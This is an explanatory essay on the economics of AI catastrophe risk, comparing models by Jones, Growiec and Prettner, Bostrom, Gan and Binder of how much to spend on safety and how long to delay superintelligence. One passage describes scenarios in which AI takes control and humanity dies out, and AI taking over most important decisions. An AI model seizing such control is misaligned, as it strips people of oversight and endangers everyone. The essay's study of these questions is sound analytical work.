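A country that stops developing AI may gain very little if a rival builds the same dangerous system, whereas closing restaurants during the pandemic gave a country some protection even if its neighbours stayed open. Suppose a delay would lower the risk by 5 points if everyone waited, but there is an 80 per cent chance that a rival carries on and creates the full danger at the original date. The expected fall in risk is then only 1 point. At $10 million per life, that would still be enough to justify the delay in the first two rows of the table, but not if AI added 10 points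 to growth.

Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that some critics, including people in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory US pause without an international agreement. The bill would require the government to seek one. But President Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and again opposed what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

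AI Futures Project thinks an American pause would be useful even if China carried on. It puts the American lead at 4 to 8 months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up, because much Chinese progress comes from copying American models and methods. If American companies released less capable models, Chinese companies would have less to copy. A pause would also give American companies time to improve their security, which is too weak to keep a foreign government from stealing their best models. These are good reasons to expect a domestic delay of about a year to achieve something, but a longer one would probably need an agreement with China.

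Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose limiting the computation used to train AI and tracking chips to check that countries comply. They think this would work if governments adopted it today, but acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist and that better AI methods could make the limits less effective. Any estimate of what a long delay would achieve should therefore account for the chance that no agreement is reached or that one collapses.

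If a delay collapsed, the result could be dangerous because chips would have kept accumulating in the meantime. AI Futures Project warns that companies could then use the spare computing power to develop AI very quickly. The computing power used to train AI has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, according to Gan. At that rate, a company that paused for a year would have about four times as much computing power when it restarted.

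Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing power for research doubles its speed. On that assumption, if a company pauses for 12 months and then returns to full speed, work that would have taken 18 months takes about 11, so the final model arrives about 5 months late instead of 12. The lost output would be smaller than the table's estimate, but people would also have less time to respond to each new model during the most dangerous stage.

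Companies could instead use the extra computing power for safety research. Gan points out that a company restarting a year late could keep to its original pace with an eighth of its computing power, rather than the half it would once have needed, and so free up the rest. But a company in a race has a strong reason to use the rest to go faster, so the full year's delay would probably last only if a speed limit followed the pause.

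## What published models of AI risk and delay conclude

Several researchers have modeled how much to give up for protection against AI, and their recommendations range from launching it immediately to never building it. None of them uses a past policy to set the value of that protection. Jones opens with the losses from Covid-19 but says the comparison is limited, partly because the pandemic was short. His calculation uses only a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million. Other models compare years of life directly, so they don't need a dollar value.

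### How much to spend on safety

Jones assumes that companies will develop AI and asks what share of output to spend on making it safer. People who pay for safety research consume less of other things, but unlike a delay, this spending doesn't postpone AI or its benefits.

In his model, a single catastrophe may kill everyone at the end of the next decade, and spending lowers its probability. People should spend until the last dollar costs them as much welfare as it saves, which gives

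spending on safety ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, so $10 million per life divided by consumption of $56,000 per person a year gives about 180. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 per cent, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 per cent.

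The full model lets all three terms change as spending rises. In the baseline, AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part. Optimal spending is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. Counting one future generation as large as the present population raises optimal spending to 29.5 per cent of GDP a year.

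Jones also ran 10 million simulations with risks between 0 and 2 per cent and a wide range of other inputs. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent, where the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it.

The baseline doesn't pass the break-even test, however. Spending 15.8 per cent of output for ten years costs about $134,000 per American. At $10 million per life, cutting risk by 0.33 percentage points is worth only $33,000, and removing the entire 1 per cent would be worth $100,000. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper, which measures spending as a fraction of ten years' income but the value of life in single years of consumption, so life counts for ten times too much. With matching units, the first dollar spent on safety in the baseline brings a benefit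 of about 40 cents, and the best level of spending is zero, as it would be in most of the simulations.

With the units corrected, the same equation still supports heavy spending if the risk is higher. It gives 15.8 per cent of GDP at a risk of 10 per cent, and 8.3 per cent at a risk of 5 per cent. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are between 5 and 10 per cent. Anyone who accepts those estimates has a selfish reason to spend heavily on safety, but someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent doesn't, at least on Jones's other inputs.

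One of those inputs, the effectiveness of spending, is a guess. It is also hard to see how safety research could absorb 15.8 per cent of American output, more than $4 trillion a year. Spending may be far more effective than the model implies for the first few billion dollars and nearly useless by the last trillion.

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley reach a similar conclusion with ordinary cost-benefit analysis. As Jones describes their work, they argue that governments can justify large spending against existential risk without giving any weight to future generations. Lowering the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point avoids 340,000 expected deaths in the United States, which is worth $3.4 trillion at $10 million per life. But a programme's supporters would still have to show that it would lower the risk by that much.

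### How much extinction risk faster growth is worth

In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks instead what risk of extinction people should accept if AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year. Like his spending model, the paper uses the value of a statistical life (VSL) and does not draw on any past policy.

In its simplest version, people can run a dangerous AI for as long as they like. Each year of use raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries the same small chance of killing everyone. They should continue as long as

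yearly extinction risk × value of a year of life ≤ extra growth

where the value of a year of life is a multiple of yearly consumption. Jones puts it at 6 for Americans today. If the yearly risk is 1 per cent, the left side is 6 per cent, so the AI is worth running. If the risk is 2 per cent, the left side is 12 per cent, and people should switch it off immediately.

As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable to them, so at some point they should stop running the AI. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1 per cent, they should stop when a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on their relative risk aversion, or how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a risk aversion of 1, doubling consumption adds the same amount of welfare however rich people already are. They would run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times as rich and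 accept a 33 per cent chance of extinction. At a risk aversion of 2, they would stop after four and a half years, 57 per cent richer, having accepted a 4 per cent chance.

Poor people should be more willing to gamble on AI than rich people, because extra consumption is worth more to them. A single world policy would therefore be too cautious for some people and too reckless for others, even if everyone agreed on the size of the risk.

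Jones's second version has a one-time risk when AI arrives:

highest acceptable risk = 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI if it goes well)

With a risk aversion of 2 and today's consumption set at 1, a year's welfare is 7 minus one divided by consumption. That makes it 6 today, and it can never exceed 7. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, and the discounted sum of all future welfare is 325. If AI raises growth to 10 per cent, the sum is 341.7. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 325 ÷ 341.7, or 4.9 per cent. Even infinite consumption from the first day would raise the sum only to 350 and the acceptable risk to 7.1 per cent.

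| Relative risk aversion | Growth of 10 per cent | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10 per cent and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

The last column assumes that AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years in this simple model. At a risk aversion of 2, the longer lives raise the sum of welfare from 341.7 to 458. The increase is this large because extra years of life don't lose their value, whereas extra consumption is worth less to people who already have plenty.

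Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. If AI brings infinite consumption but does not lengthen lives, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, because the future that could be lost counts for more. If AI also halves the death rate, a lower discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent, because every later generation would live longer too.

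That 91 per cent is the highest risk worth taking if the only alternative is never to have AI. If people could get the same medicine 50 years later at a much lower risk, nearly all of those later generations would still benefit from it. Jones leaves out safety research and acknowledges that it may be best to wait until the risk can fall no further. He also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, although many people think extinction is much worse.

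Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider AI that can do every economically valuable job better than people can. They ask how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept for the resulting growth, and how much the planner would pay to avoid the risk. The method is to compare expected welfare across scenarios:

expected welfare = sum over the scenarios of (probability × welfare)

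In the best scenario, AI shares human goals and the economy grows about as fast as the stock of computers and robots, possibly 20 to 30 per cent a year. In the bad scenarios, AI takes control and humanity dies out, either immediately or later. The planner would pay a great deal to lower the risk, and might prefer never to build such an AI if some of the risk can't be removed.

They therefore think the world spends alarmingly little on AI safety. Their *Paradox of Doom* argued that people who fear extinction become less willing to pay for the future. The two results are compatible because people may be unwilling to pay for protection that a planner should fund.

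Growiec and Prettner's advice against building AI depends on welfare having an upper limit, which means that very fast growth adds little to it. In Jones's model with a risk aversion of 2, raising growth from 10 to 25 per cent lifts the acceptable risk only from 4.9 to 6.1 per cent. If welfare has no limit, enough wealth can outweigh almost any chance of extinction, although they find that the planner would still pay a lot to reduce the risk. A more practical objection is that no government can act as planner for the world. Growiec and Prettner also expect AI to take over most important decisions once it outperforms people, because firms that keep slow human managers would lose to those that don't. Someone who thinks that laws could keep people in charge would estimate a lower risk.

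### Why counting only living people favours short delays

The philosopher Nick Bostrom asks which launch date for superintelligence would give people now alive the most expected years of life. He uses neither the value of a statistical life (VSL) nor a past policy. He compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who is deciding whether and when to have a dangerous operation.

He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would stop ageing and give them about 1,400. If the choice is to launch now or never, launching gives more expected years whenever

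(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

This holds at any extinction risk below 97 per cent. If AI added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Usually people could also wait while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom assumes that each year of safety work removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. Waiting costs lives too, because some people die before AI can save them. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

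(death rate before AI − death rate after AI) ÷ (death rate before AI + rate of safety progress)

Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, so he sets the death rate before AI at 2.5 per cent a year. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, his formula gives a break-even risk of 19 per cent. At that level, another year of work would save about 1.9 per cent of people from a catastrophe, but about 2 per cent would lose their chance of a very long life through ordinary deaths. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, it falls to this level after nine years. Bostrom gives the following waiting times.

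| Share of risk removed each year | Starting risk of 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow progress in reducing risk favours an early launch because waiting achieves little. Very fast progress also favours one because the work is soon done. But the results for slow progress depend heavily on the assumptions. With a starting risk of 50 per cent and progress of 1 per cent, the best wait rises from zero to 29 years if people discount future years of life at 3 per cent. It falls back to zero if life after AI would also be twice as good.

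Bostrom uses an annual death rate of 2.5 per cent, but only about 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, which is less than 0.8 per cent. His figure gives the right average lifespan but overstates how many people would die during a short wait. At today's rate, and with progress of 10 per cent a year, waiting would be worthwhile until the risk fell to about 6 per cent, not 19. The death rate will rise as the people now alive get older, so the true threshold lies between 6 and 19 per cent. Even so, a starting risk of 20 per cent would justify waiting for several years instead of eight months.

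Bostrom thinks the most valuable time to pause is just after companies have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely, because researchers could then test the actual system. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In this version of the model, the best pause often lasts between a few months and a few years. He warns that a badly designed pause could drive the work into secret or military projects, or become a permanent ban, and he says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

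Medicine could also improve without superintelligence. If ordinary research sharply slowed ageing, most people could wait decades for a safer launch. Bostrom works out what would follow from such a breakthrough but doesn't estimate how likely it is, so his main results may favour launching too early.

Many readers disliked Bostrom's whole approach. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and what living people want for them. He thinks most people would find it absurd to be asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept in return for living to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, though he would not give every person a veto.

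Bostrom considers people's concern for their families and argues that its effects roughly cancel out. A grandmother may want a later AI launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they may want an earlier one for hers. This answers the objection about relatives alive today, but not the objection that people want humanity to continue after them, which Bostrom leaves for later work.

Critics in online forums have also pointed out that the model gives the same value to a 50 per cent chance that everyone dies and the certain death of half of humanity. Few people would agree to kill half the world so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, yet gambling with everyone's life is arguably worse, since it may leave no survivors to rebuild. Bostrom can reply that choosing victims is wrong for reasons unrelated to life expectancy, but if so, life expectancy alone isn't enough to decide when to launch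 superintelligence.

### What a year of safety research might achieve

Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both a limit on monthly risk and a delay of at most a year, and what the customers of AI companies would lose. His model converts neither lives nor services into money, so it uses no VSL and no past policy. Its central equation is

monthly risk = (danger of the current model + danger of each advance × speed) × e^(−safety knowledge)

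The first term in the brackets grows with the time a dangerous model is in use. The second depends on how fast companies move to stronger models. Safety knowledge reduces both terms by the same proportion, and it accumulates as companies devote computing power to research.

The numbers come from the AI Futures Project's example, in which 18 months of development at full speed carry a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. In Gan's plan, companies first spend a year using all their computing power for safety research, then carry out the 18 months of development. Computing power quadruples during the first year, so an eighth of it is enough to keep development at its original pace, and the rest goes to safety. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 per cent.

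Customers get no services for 30 months. Services return to normal once development is complete, so over five years customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received. Under Gan's central assumption about how productive safety research is, a milder plan with seven and a half months of research would also leave a risk of 8 per cent, but customers would lose only 4.1 per cent.

These losses are small compared with the risk removed. If AI services were worth as much each year as everything Americans now produce, losing 13 per cent of five years' value would cost about $55,000 per person. At $10 million per life, the plan would need to lower the risk by 0.55 percentage points to justify that cost, and it lowers the risk by 67 points. Even if the starting risk were only 5 per cent, the same proportional reduction would remove more than 4 points.

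The results therefore depend on how well safety research works, which Gan estimates from a judgement rather than a measurement. He treats the AI Futures Project's cap on risk, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent, as a one-year pause with the usual amount of safety research. From this he calculates that each month of research must remove 8.3 per cent of all later risk. Under that assumption, a plan with far more research is bound to look good. The 8 per cent result allows for research being about 30 per cent less productive than this, but if research had less than 57 per cent of the assumed productivity, no plan could keep both promises.

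He also assumes that lessons from early models still apply to later ones and that the danger ends when development is complete. If half the early knowledge became useless, the plan would need research to be more productive than he assumes. If research achieved nothing, slowing down could increase the risk. In one of his examples, limits on computing power for development raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points because each dangerous model stays in use longer.

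Gan's model agrees with Bostrom's advice to pause late, when AI is very advanced. The model's best time to pause is usually the start of the 18 months, but by then AI already does all software engineering. If stronger models made safety research three times as productive and half of early knowledge was lost, the best time would move to about the ninth month.

### Why the advice is opposed

Some of these models concern different questions. Jones's acceptable risk of 29 per cent comes from comparing AI now with no AI ever, so it doesn't justify launching at a 28 per cent risk if a few years of work would halve that risk. His spending model doesn't address when to launch. Much of the disagreement about timing comes from differences in what researchers count as losses from waiting.

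*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) includes the chance that something else, such as a nuclear war, destroys humanity before AI arrives. Waiting is then worthwhile as long as another year of safety work reduces the risk from AI by more than the yearly risk from everything else. Binder found that accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. The table applies this rule and Bostrom's formula to the same rates of safety progress. The 0.1 per cent yearly risk from other dangers is only an example.

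| What waiting costs | Launch at this risk if progress is 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% of people die each year, and AI would give them 1,400 years (Bostrom) | 69% | 19% | 3.4% |
| The same, but AI would add only 20 years | 24% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| 0.76% of people die each year, and AI would give them 1,400 years | 39% | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% chance each year that something else ends humanity (Binder's rule) | 9% | 0.9% | 0.1% |

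With a starting risk of 10 per cent and progress of 10 per cent a year, Bostrom's assumptions favour launching at once. Given the same figures, someone who cares only about humanity's survival would wait 22 years, even if they agreed with Bostrom on every fact about AI.

The acceptable level of risk also depends on what AI would bring. If it mainly makes people richer, and the benefit of extra wealth falls quickly as they do, even a 5 per cent risk is too high, which is close to Growiec and Prettner's position. If it gives people centuries of extra life, Jones and Bostrom both find much larger risks acceptable. A forecast about medicine can therefore change the advice more than a forecast about growth.

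In these formulas, the starting risk, which people argue about most, affects how long to wait before launching but not how low the risk must fall first. On Bostrom's assumptions, if safety work halves the risk every year, someone who puts the starting risk at 80 per cent would launch two years later than someone who puts it at 20 per cent. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the gap would be 13 years.
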